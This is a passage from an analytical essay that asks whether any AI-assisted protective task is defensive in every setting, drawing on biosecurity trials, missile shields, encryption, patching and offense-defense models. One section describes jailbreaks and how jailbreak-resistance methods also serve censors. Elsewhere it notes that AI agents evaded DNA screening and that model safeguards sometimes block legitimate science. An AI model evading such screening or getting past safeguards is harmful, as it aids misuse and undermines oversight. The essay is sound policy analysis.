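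The researchers made none of the molecules, so the experiment did not show how toxic the new ones actually were or whether anyone could manufacture them. A weapon also has to survive storage and reach its victims. But the experiment did show that a company can't remove the dangerous knowledge from this kind of model without losing the useful part, because the model has to recognize poisons to keep them out of medicines.

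Since then, there have been several attempts to deal with the problem. In 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held a global conference on AI in Morocco. That year, more than 170 scientists who use AI to design proteins also signed voluntary commitments, including one to order DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Developers have also tried leaving out some training data. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on genomes from across the living world, but not on those of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. It performed poorly on those viruses, though another group later found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses in order to stop them. A developer who prevents a coding model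 from running code faces much the same trade-off.

### Testing the screens on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. This protects people only if the software still recognizes a dangerous protein after an AI system has redesigned it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues in the journal *Science*, tested whether the software does.

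The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants. They then ran the variants through screening programs of the kind DNA companies use, and the programs missed many of them. Before publishing, the team told the software makers and worked with them on fixes. The updated programs caught on average about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

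Most of this project was work an attacker would do. It became defensive when the finders gave the result to people who could fix the problem, as in the search for PHP flaws. The fix also reached users more easily than a PHP patch does, because only a few companies run the screening software. Those companies could update it without showing outsiders what had changed, whereas security researchers have to publish a patch before everyone can install it. *Science* agreed to leave the most sensitive data and methods out of the article, and an international biosecurity organization decides who may see them.

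The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked, and about 3 percent of those most likely to work still passed screening. The screening programs will also need repeated testing. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on several biology tasks, including evading such screening. Screening also doesn't help when companies don't use it, and it was voluntary for the industry when Esvelt testified in 2021.

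### How much AI helps people in the laboratory

The danger of a published list or a predictive model depends partly on how many people could act on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI increases that number. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a safe stand-in.

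The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference small enough to be chance. More people succeeded with AI than without it in four of the five tasks, and the AI group generally got further through the steps. Combining all the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly lowered the chance of success or greatly raised it.

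Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore much better evidence that the work is hard for beginners than that AI doesn't help them.

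One of the researchers wrote for the evaluation organization METR (2026) that the result had surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The researcher also warned that such a trial may understate what AI can do in practice, because participants were still learning to use the models. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

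A later study of the participants' conversations, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that the models often gave wrong advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only reason for the weak result. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so a trial with current models might find a larger effect, though better advice alone would not teach anyone to work carefully with living cells.

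The newest human trial is much smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-release test of whether novices planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus got more help from Beam than from Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model helped materially. But the trial had few participants, one of whom was a large outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models is also better for finding out whether a release adds to existing risk than for measuring how much either model helps.

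AI makes a clearer difference to work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study of eight sets of biology problems, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Sorting wastewater data and ranking unknown viruses, both in the table above, are also done largely on a computer. A similar gain in analysis could help a health agency notice an outbreak sooner, and could also help someone else compile the kind of virus ranking that Esvelt would not want to exist.

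These trials give little direct evidence about defensive work. Making vaccines takes many of the same laboratory skills as the virus tasks, so if AI hardly helped novices with those tasks, it probably wouldn't have helped them much with vaccines either. But trained scientists design vaccines and investigate outbreaks, and they may benefit more because they can ask precise questions and recognize a wrong answer. They are also the people Esvelt fears would misuse a published list. Testing how much AI helps experts would therefore shed light on both defense and misuse. METR called for such studies but acknowledged that they would be harder to run.

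Evidence about AI in professional research is mixed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two agents met about 40 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that an expert who can supply the hint would get far more from them than a novice would. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026).

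Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. METR's article supports preparing safeguards early but notes that they sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, a drawback that grows as the models become more useful to science.

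Forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Hong trial produced a stronger result, with AI making novices five times as likely to succeed. They did not forecast how many natural outbreaks the same models might help health agencies catch early.

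## Whether any task is defensive in every setting

Monitoring sewage helps an attacker very little, while a credible ranking of unknown viruses could help one a great deal. But even this judgment about sewage monitoring assumes that a health agency does it and keeps parts of its map private. A task that was defensive in itself would never help anyone attack, no matter who did it or who got the result.

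Attack here means deliberate harm to other people, including harm that a government does to its own citizens. A task helps an attack if it leaves the attacker better placed than if nobody had done the task. The strict test covers every setting, so a task fails if it helps an attack in even one realistic case. The task must also protect somebody, which is why translating a poem isn't defensive even though it rarely helps an attacker.

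### Four objections

Four arguments suggest that protective tasks cannot pass the strict test.

- The skill objection: Doing the task well takes a skill. The same skill is useful for attacking, and people other than defenders can direct it. So a system that can do the task can also help with an attack.
- The information objection: The task produces a result that shows where somebody is weak. Attackers can get the result, or hear enough about it. So the task helps them, at least until the defenders act on it.
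- The shield objection: Some people hold back from attacking because they fear what the victim or its allies would do in return. Protection reduces that fear. So it removes a reason not to attack.
- The bad-cause objection: Protection makes a thing harder to attack or change, whatever the thing is. Some of the things people protect do harm to others. So protecting them helps the harm continue.

The skill objection is mainly about a model's capability. A hospital that asks an existing model for one more patch does not make the model better at hacking. The objection has more force against a company that trains a model on thousands of repairs, because repairing a flaw starts with searching for it, and defenders and intruders share some of the steps in that search.

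The information objection fails if defenders can keep the result secret or act on it before anyone else can, as the companies that screen DNA orders did when they updated their software. The other two objections apply even if nothing leaks and the task goes exactly as the defender planned.

### Missile shields and bunkers

A missile shield weakens the second-strike threat that helps keep countries with nuclear weapons from attacking each other. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defense against Soviet missiles so that Americans would no longer have to rely on the threat of retaliation. He conceded in that speech that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. Nielsen recounts that many analysts claimed the shield would make the United States more willing to strike first and might provoke the Soviet Union into an ill-judged action.

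Russia and China object to Golden Dome, the shield that President Donald Trump ordered in 2025. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, reports that their joint statement described the United States first striking their nuclear forces with precise conventional weapons, perhaps together with nuclear ones, and then using the shield to stop a "radically weakened retaliatory strike".

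Because of this sequence, even a shield that stops only some warheads could matter. Suppose a shield can stop 50 warheads and the other country has 1,000. Against a full attack the shield is nearly useless, because 950 warheads get through. But if a surprise strike has already destroyed 960 of the 1,000, the shield can stop the 40 that remain, so it is far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits.

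Russia and China renewed their complaint a year later, according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over ‘Golden Dome’ plans* (2026). They have an interest in keeping the United States vulnerable, and Russia has its own missile defense around Moscow, so the complaint proves little by itself.

Lamb and Grego (2026), two American physicists without that interest, make a related argument in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*. They see no prospect of an effective defense against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future. They think the attempt is dangerous anyway, because adversaries plan for what a shield might one day be able to do. The simplest response is to add warheads, and the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads has not bound either country since February 2026. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons as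 a direct response to the American withdrawal from an earlier treaty that limited missile defenses. Lamb and Grego also warn that interceptors meant to hit missiles soon after launch would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton defend the shield in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*. They argue that China and Russia are expanding their arsenals with or without it. China's has tripled since 2020, and in the 1960s the Soviet Union began developing weapons that could attack from orbit. They think a shield might make either country hesitate before a hostile act. They also note that in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, suggested that relying on defensive systems did more for peace than relying on offensive ones.

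Swope and Dalton's case may justify building the shield, but it does not make the shield intrinsically defensive. They accept that other countries could see the space-based interceptors as offensive, but say the same is true of any weapon: "How a weapon is used mainly determines whether it is defensive or offensive." On that view, a missile shield also fails the strict test. The dispute is about whether this particular owner would abuse it.

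Bunkers raise the same problem as interceptors. In the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), American intelligence agencies considered a war in which the Soviet Union had time to carry out its civil defense plans and then struck the United States first. They estimated that full sheltering and evacuation would cut immediate Soviet casualties from at least 162 million to at least 30 million. The shelters could hold only about 11 percent of city dwellers, so most of the protection depended on moving as many as 92 million people out of the cities. This takes days of warning, which a country can give itself if it chooses when the war begins.

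There is less evidence that the bunkers made Soviet leaders bolder. The agencies thought the leaders saw civil defense as an advantage but would weigh many other things in a crisis. The State Department's analysts disagreed even with that, and saw no sign that the leaders expected more than a marginal benefit.

The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued that unequal protection between the United States and the Soviet Union might persuade the Kremlin that it could strike and survive, whereas similar protection on both sides would make war less likely. If so, the danger posed by a shelter in Moscow depends partly on whether Chicago has shelters too.

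The economist Thomas Schelling had taken this reasoning further. Econlib (2016) quotes his comparison of the nuclear standoff to a duel, in which neither duelist would gain by shooting first if both knew they would live long enough to shoot back. Measures against surprise attack should therefore protect weapons before people. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, accepted the uncomfortable consequence that weapons able to hit only civilians may be more stabilizing than weapons able to destroy the enemy's missiles. A concrete silo around a missile can calm a rival while a shelter under a city alarms it, so anyone who classifies the two by what they protect would probably misjudge which one is threatening.

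### Encryption and models that resist jailbreaks

The status-quo definition of defensive technology already led to the hypothetical case of a dictator whose models monitor the internet. Protection has also served people who harm others in real cases, and several involve encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with organized criminals, by planting software on the phones rather than breaking the encryption. By 2023 the European police agency Europol had counted more than 6,500 arrests. Until the police got in, EncroChat had protected plans for drug shipments and murders as well as it would have protected a lawyer's notes.

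Ransomware gangs also use encryption to attack. In 2022 South Korean researchers found a mistake in the Hive gang's encryption that gave victims a way to recover their files without paying. Better encryption would have prevented that recovery.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Making models resist jailbreaks stops people from extracting help with malware or weapons, so it looks purely defensive, but the same methods work whatever the developer wants the model to refuse. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, go through these methods stage by stage. Developers and censors alike can filter the training data, train the finished model to prefer some answers to others, and add instructions or filters that act while people use it.

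Their strongest evidence comes from China. Regulators there reportedly require companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched a Chinese model write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged the finished text.

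Censorship can closely resemble ordinary safety work. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. Developers must not use a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must also check their models for back doors and repair security flaws, as any careful company would. The model must refuse questions that obviously invite illegal content and answer all others. But the listed risks include undermining national unity and social stability, and ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* describes political censorship as the standard's bottom line.

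If a company makes a censored model harder to jailbreak, the model becomes harder to misuse for crime but also harder to question about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship. They do not adopt this view, and they oppose stopping research on safeguards, because without safeguards criminals could use models more easily and some users would come to harm.

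The Chinese cases show that censors use the same kinds of methods, but not that published jailbreak research improved Chinese censorship. A government can also censor without this research, for example by banning foreign models, as China does. Both points suggest that publishing one more defense does little harm. Jailbreak resistance still fails the strict test, though, because a censor who uses the defense gets some benefit from it.

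### Writing and installing patches

Patching is perhaps the most natural candidate for a task that is defensive in itself, and AI systems have become useful at it. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. The average cost per task was about $152. Google DeepMind reported the same year that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing the work.

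But a published patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, as the early release of the PHP fix did. In 2008 the computer scientist David Brumley and colleagues built software that generated exploits from five Microsoft programs and their official patches, usually within minutes. In 2025 two Israeli researchers, Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet, reported that an AI system could turn published flaws into working exploits in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each.

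A patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, which matters most when users are slow to install it. The makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, published a patch in March 2017. The credit bureau Equifax did not install it on one system, and starting in May, intruders used the flaw to steal the records of about 147 million people.

Some repairs reveal much less to attackers. CodeMender also changed part of libwebp, an image library, so that it checks its memory limits before writing. In 2023, attackers had used a memory flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones. According to Google DeepMind, such checks would have made that flaw and most others like it useless to attackers. An attacker who studies the change learns that the library now has more checks, but not where any particular flaw was. Removing a whole class of flaws therefore comes closer to being defensive in every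 setting than repairing a single flaw does.

Attackers learn almost nothing when someone installs a published patch, since the patch is already public. But anyone who can install software on other people's machines can also install malware. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden a back door in updates to a SolarWinds network management program, and that about 18,000 customers had installed those updates.

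Even a genuine patch can help an intruder. In 2025 the security firm Red Canary described hackers who broke into servers through a known flaw and then patched it. The patch kept rival hackers out and made the servers look safe to anyone scanning for the flaw.

### Proving that software meets its specification

Programmers can try to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of searching for flaws one by one. They write a specification, which states precisely what the program must and must not do, and then a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it. A separate, much simpler program checks every step of the proof. Buterin's *d/acc* includes this method, called formal verification, among the advances that could make computers much more secure.

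Formal verification has worked well on small, important programs. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. In 2015 DARPA gave hackers access to one part of the computer on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4, and they failed to reach the flight controls from there.

AI could remove much of the labor. Bengio and colleagues note that better mathematical reasoning also makes models better at verifying safety-critical software, and that some systems pair a general model with a program that checks each step. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave ordinary commercial models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, but on only 27 percent in Lean, a language that mathematicians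 also use. Models have since become much better at formal proof, so these figures probably understate their current ability.

A valid proof guarantees only what its specification states, and only if its assumptions hold. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs, mostly where the verified code met unverified code or relied on a mistaken assumption. The same year, Mathy Vanhoef published an attack on the encryption that protects Wi-Fi. Researchers had correctly proved the method secure a decade earlier, but their proof did not cover a device installing the same key twice.

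The information objection applies less to proof than to patching, because a finished proof shows that a program meets its specification instead of exposing a weakness. At most, attackers learn to look elsewhere. But when a program does not meet its specification, the proof attempt fails, often at a point that helps locate the bug. An attacker could therefore run the same AI system on somebody else's code and use the failed proofs to find bugs.

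Criminals can also verify their own software. The mistake that helped Hive's victims was the kind that verification can rule out. A gang that proved its encryption correct would leave its victims less chance of recovering their files.

### Encryption that withstands quantum computers

The American standards agency, NIST, published its first three main post-quantum standards in 2024. Cloudflare reported in late 2025 that post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the human web traffic it handled. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 have made the move to post-quantum cryptography more urgent.

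Installing a standard cipher takes little skill that would help an attacker, and the standard is already public. Designing a cipher requires skill at breaking ciphers, which an attacker could also use. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption that had survived years of scrutiny. Their attack ran in about an hour on a single processor core. It was valuable defensive work because it came before people relied on SIKE, but the same skill applied to a cipher in daily use would expose everyone who uses it.

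The strongest objections to calling encryption defensive in every setting are the two that concern its owner. Criminals can use post-quantum ciphers on their phones and in their ransomware, and an army can use them to hide its preparations for an attack. A stronger cipher would have protected Japan when it attacked Midway in 1942, because American codebreakers had read enough of its naval messages to expect the attack and have the fleet waiting.

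### Clean air and protective equipment

Work on air filters is the best candidate for a task that is defensive in every setting, since it reveals little about any pathogen and filters remove particles whichever virus is present. But an AI system that models a building's airflow to decide where filters should go could also show how something harmful would spread there. The building's owner can keep the airflow model private and still install the filters.

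The evidence that air filters prevent illness is weaker than their reputation suggests. In 2021, doctors at a Cambridge hospital found that portable filters removed detectable coronavirus from the air of a COVID-19 ward. But a 2023 review led by the University of East Anglia, covering 32 studies from real settings such as schools and care homes, found no strong evidence that treating the air reduced infections. Most trials begun during the pandemic had not yet reported results. So a task can be harmless to the rest of the world and still protect people less than its supporters hope.

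Filters have also served attackers. The Soviet plant in Sverdlovsk needed them to make an anthrax weapon without killing people nearby. According to Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet program, the plant leaked anthrax in 1979 because workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery before anyone had replaced it. The filter protected the city, but it also allowed the weapons work to continue there.

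Protective equipment that people wear is more useful to attackers than a filter in a school ceiling, because it goes where the wearer goes, while the filter protects only the people inside the school. At Loos in September 1915, the British army released chlorine and sent its infantry forward behind the gas in protective hoods. Without the hoods, the attack would have been much harder to attempt.

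### How the candidates compare

| Task | Does the skill help attackers? | Does the result inform attackers? | Does it free its holder to attack? | Can it protect a harmful cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and publishing a patch | Yes, because the writer has to understand the flaw | Yes, until users install it | Possibly, if the holder fears hacking in return | Yes |
| Installing a published patch | Yes, because the same access can install a back door | Hardly | Possibly, for the same reason | Yes, on a criminal's server |
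| Proving that a program meets its specification | Yes, because a failed proof can reveal a bug | Only if the proof fails | Possibly, for the same reason | Yes, including ransomware |
| Adopting post-quantum encryption | Hardly, though designing it does | Hardly | Yes, because it hides preparations | Yes |
| Filtering the air in buildings | Hardly | Only if a model of the airflow leaks | Rarely, as in a weapons plant | Rarely |
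| Making masks and protective suits | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, if the attacker uses gas or germs | Yes |

None of the tasks passes. The column on harmful causes does the most damage, because it has a counterexample in every row.

The answer is partly a matter of logic. A tool that protects whoever uses it also protects attackers, as the ransomware gang's network monitor does, and a safer attacker may find it easier to attack. So the tool seems defensive in itself because it protects anyone, but for the same reason it fails the strict test of being defensive in every setting.

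### Is the test too strict?

By that reasoning seat belts aren't defensive either, since a bank robber's driver can wear one. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws saved lives. They found no clear sign of the effect the economist Sam Peltzman had argued for in 1975, that people in safer cars drive more dangerously and put pedestrians at risk. A test that puts seat belts in the same class as missile shields is no use for choosing between projects.

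One answer is that the strict test still has a narrower use in checking claims that a task is safe to give to an untrusted AI system, or safe to publish for everybody, because the task is defensive in itself. The test shows that such claims are false for the best candidates proposed so far, so people who make them have to say something about the setting, such as who will hold the result or what the holder could do with it.

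A better test counts a task as helping attackers only if it gives them a real advantage over their victims, not merely a benefit that everybody shares. Seat belts pass because the robber's driver gains nothing that the police driver lacks. Filters in ordinary buildings pass too. A missile shield fails because it may let one side strike without suffering the consequences, and publishing a patch fails while many users have yet to install it. This looser test sorts the cases as most people would. But whether an advantage is real depends on its size and how long it lasts, so a single counterexample no longer settles the matter.

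Defenders of protective work can reply more directly to the shield objection. A shield does not launch missiles, so if a government with a shield starts a war, the government made that choice, and it seems unfair to blame the people who built the shield. English courts reason similarly when they separate carrying an object from an assault that somebody later commits with it.

This reply is strong where protection is general. Food, roads and hospitals also make it easier for a country to fight, but people don't call farming offensive. If the shield objection counted against everything that leaves an aggressor better off, it would count against almost every useful activity. So the objection fails against both patching and clean air, except in unusual places such as a weapons plant.

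The reply is weaker where the protection removes the danger that was holding the attacker back. A missile shield does little except weaken retaliation, and the hoods at Loos protected the British from gas that they themselves had just released. Other people also react to a protection before its holder has decided how to use it. If Lamb and Grego are right, Russia and China will build more weapons because of what a future American president might do, and Americans will be in more danger even if every president is peaceful. The builder of a shield can foresee this reaction, so it should count in judging the task.

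A similar reply does not answer the bad-cause objection, because the harm does not depend on a later choice. A censor's model refuses political questions from the day the company switches it on.

### One fix on one named server

The candidates so far are all general types of task, and a specific one may do better. Suppose a hospital technician tells an AI agent to "install this fix on our server". The server holds patients' appointments, and the fix is a PHP update that the agent confirms came from PHP's maintainers. The update is already public, so installing it reveals nothing new, and the work takes only ordinary skill. The hospital is not planning to attack anyone, and its appointments harm no one. None of the four objections seems to apply to this task.

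Whether "install this fix on our server" is a defensive task depends largely on whose server it is, though. In February 2024 British police and their partners took over the servers of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware gangs. The gang's administrator said the police had probably got in through a PHP flaw, because the gang had been too lazy to update. The police did not confirm this. If it is true, an agent that installed the fix would have kept a criminal business running, using the same file and the same steps as it would for a legitimate one.

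Naming the hospital in the instruction removes this problem, because the hospital is then safer whoever installs the fix. But this doesn't make the task intrinsically defensive. As with the report sent to PHP's maintainers, it only moves the context into the description. If naming the owner were enough, almost any task would count as intrinsically defensive once someone described its setting fully enough, and the word "intrinsic" would add nothing.

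Whether even the named task is defensive depends on who does it. The intruders whom Red Canary described had also installed a genuine fix on somebody else's server, and the owner was worse off for believing that the server was safe. The task is defensive only in context, because a description that excludes those intruders has to specify that the hospital authorized the work and that nobody had already broken in.

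It is still much more likely to be defensive than a general permission to "patch systems", because the hospital can check most of the relevant context before the agent starts. The hospital knows whose server it is and where the fix came from, and it can look for intruders first. Whether a missile shield or a published cipher is defensive depends on what its holders do for decades afterwards, which nobody can check on the day of release.

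## Estimating whether attackers or defenders gain more

Any protective task can help an attacker in some setting, but how much it helps varies enormously, and labeling a task as defensive or not hides that difference. Anyone deciding whether to fund or release a tool can instead estimate whether attackers or defenders would gain more if it spread, and by how much.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on what counts as a gain. Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings people have given the balance, including spending, damage and the difficulty of the work. These measures can favor different sides, since a country may outspend its attackers and suffer little damage as a result. Lohn doubts that working out which side is ahead is very useful, because the goal is to help defenders either way. An estimate is more useful if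 it compares the same systems with and without a particular tool.

### Why more effort on both sides can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. One common definition treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, it needs $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change with the amounts spent. A wall along half a border does little good because invaders can go around it, but doubling the spending would extend it along the whole border. In 1940 Germany got around the Maginot Line, which covered only part of France's eastern border. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides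 had spent twice as much.

They found the same pattern in a simple model of the search for software flaws. An attacker gains a flaw by finding one that the defenders have missed:

expected flaws gained = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws in the software. A and D are the attacker's and defender's effort, in units that each find one flaw on average. The "min" terms are there because nobody can find more flaws than exist. Suppose the software has 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds 10, the attacker expects to find 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker expects 25. If each finds 90, the attacker expects 9 again, and if each finds all 100, it expects none.

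When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching for flaws therefore does little for defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports Rescorla's conclusion at low effort, but not once defenders can find most of the flaws.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce it, though it could also arise without them. Two of these conditions are that a defender who fully covers a weak point can stop attacks there, and that covering every weak point is possible. They doubt that a warship defending itself with missiles could ever cover every path an incoming missile might take. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target and the ship fires one at each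 incoming missile, about 2 missiles get through in an attack of 10, and about 20 in an attack of 100. Firing ever more interceptors would not create a solid barrier, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work.

AI makes it easier to search for flaws, which is like both sides putting in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-run effect ambiguous, because more effort helps attackers at first, but defenders benefit if automated tools lead everyone to the same flaws. They expected defenders to win decisively only if defenders' tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

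### A worked example

Finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix, so an estimate should include installation. Let a be the chance that attackers find a given flaw, d the chance that defenders find it, and f the share of systems that install the fix. On an average system, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is:

exposed flaws = N × a × (1 − d × f)

When everybody installs every fix, f is 1 and the formula matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's. The numbers below are invented, with N = 100.

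| Situation | a | d | Exposed if all install (f = 1) | Exposed if half install (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the AI tool | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8 | 9 |
| Both sides have a weak tool | 0.50 | 0.60 | 20 | 35 |
| Both sides have a strong tool | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.75 | about 50 |
| Only defenders have the weak tool | 0.10 | 0.60 | 4 | 7 |

If everybody installs the fixes, the weak tool more than doubles the number of exposed flaws, even though defenders find more flaws with it than attackers do. The strong tool cuts the number to fewer than 5. Whether AI flaw-finding seems to help attackers or defenders therefore depends on which tool is tested.

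If only half of the systems install the fixes, the strong tool gives the worst result. The average is 50 exposed flaws per system, but owners who install every fix have fewer than 5 and those who install none have 95, compared with 10 before anyone had the tool. With these numbers, the strong tool leaves the average system safer than no tool only if more than about 96 percent of systems install the fixes.

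The example assumes, among other things, that the two searches are independent, so a flaw the defenders have found is no more or less likely to turn up in the attackers' search. Without independence, the number exposed with the weak tool and full installation could be anywhere from 0, if the defenders find everything the attackers find, to 40, if the two sides' findings overlap as little as possible.

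Publishing a fix also breaks the assumption, because attackers can study it. In the worst case, they learn of every flaw that the defenders repair. If half the systems install the fixes, giving the weak tool to defenders alone then leaves 34 flaws exposed on an average system, compared with 18 if nobody has a tool. The worst case is too pessimistic as a forecast, since Mosk found that attackers used no more flaws after the Glasswing firms began publishing many more, but it shows how a purely defensive search can leave the average user worse off.

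The formula also ignores timing. An attacker who finds a flaw a year before it is fixed can do far more damage than one who finds it a day before, but the formula counts both the same. It treats all flaws as equally serious, too.

Finally, the number of flaws is fixed, whereas real software keeps changing. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models defenders of an AI system who search and repair repeatedly. They eventually block every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, each has some minimum chance of being discovered in every round, and repairs work and last. With 100 possible attacks and a 10 percent chance of finding each one per round, the paper's formula guarantees at least a 95 percent chance of finishing within 77 rounds.

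If the system keeps growing, for example because it accepts longer conversations, defenders can eventually block each particular attack and still always have at least one left unblocked, which is all an attacker needs.

### Organizations that install fixes late

The value of f may matter more than the quality of the tool. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, studied what they call trailing-edge organizations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The survey measured policies rather than installations, so 32 percent is not an estimate of f, but it suggests that f is well below 1 when attackers start using a new flaw.

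Murphy and Stone's examples include the WannaCry attack of 2017, which locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier.

They argue that many careless organizations have escaped so far only because attacks needed skilled people, who were scarce and had better targets. AI lowers the cost of each additional attack, lets less skilled people carry it out, and makes it harder for the police to identify the attacker. Criminals may therefore start attacking small companies that were never worth their time before.

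AI helps these organizations too, but more slowly. Writing patches faster would not help much, because software makers already repair most reported flaws in time. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, says makers met its deadline for repairing 96.9 percent of the flaws it reported. In the example, a tool that writes patches therefore has little effect on f.

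Software that keeps a list of a company's machines could do more, and might have found the forgotten server through which intruders entered Equifax. But every company's network is different, and adapting the software to an old network can take months or years.

Murphy and Stone based their forecast on economic reasoning and on cases from before attackers had capable AI. A wave of attacks that reused a few old flaws would not have appeared in Mosk's data, so Mosk's finding does not refute the forecast.

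### Six factors that affect the balance

Someone estimating a, d and f for a real tool needs to know what affects them. Corsi and colleagues list six factors, each with two parts. They applied the list to disinformation, and the last column of the table below applies it to a tool that finds software flaws.

| Factor | The two parts | Effect for a flaw-finding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability potential | How many fields the system can work in, and how good it is in each | Better reasoning about code raises both a and d |
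| Accessibility and control | Who can use it and at what cost, and how complex their exchanges with it can be | Restricting it to software makers raises d more than a |
| Adaptability | How easily people can modify it, and how easily its skills transfer to other systems | Criminals can retrain a downloadable model to stop refusing, which raises a |
| Proliferation, diffusion and release methods | How much control the developer keeps over distribution, and how easily the system runs elsewhere | A small open model reaches more attackers and more poorly funded defenders |
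| Safeguards and mitigations | Technical limits such as refusals, and monitoring and audits | Refusing to write exploits lowers a, but also d if testers need them |
| Sociotechnical context | International stability, and the strength of regulation | A law requiring prompt updates would raise f |

Most of the factors can help both sides, so the list alone is not enough to determine which side gains more. Corsi and colleagues have not yet found a way to measure the factors, and two careful people could consider all six and still disagree. The list is more useful for catching omissions, such as when a company describes its safeguards at length but forgets that anyone can download and modify the model.

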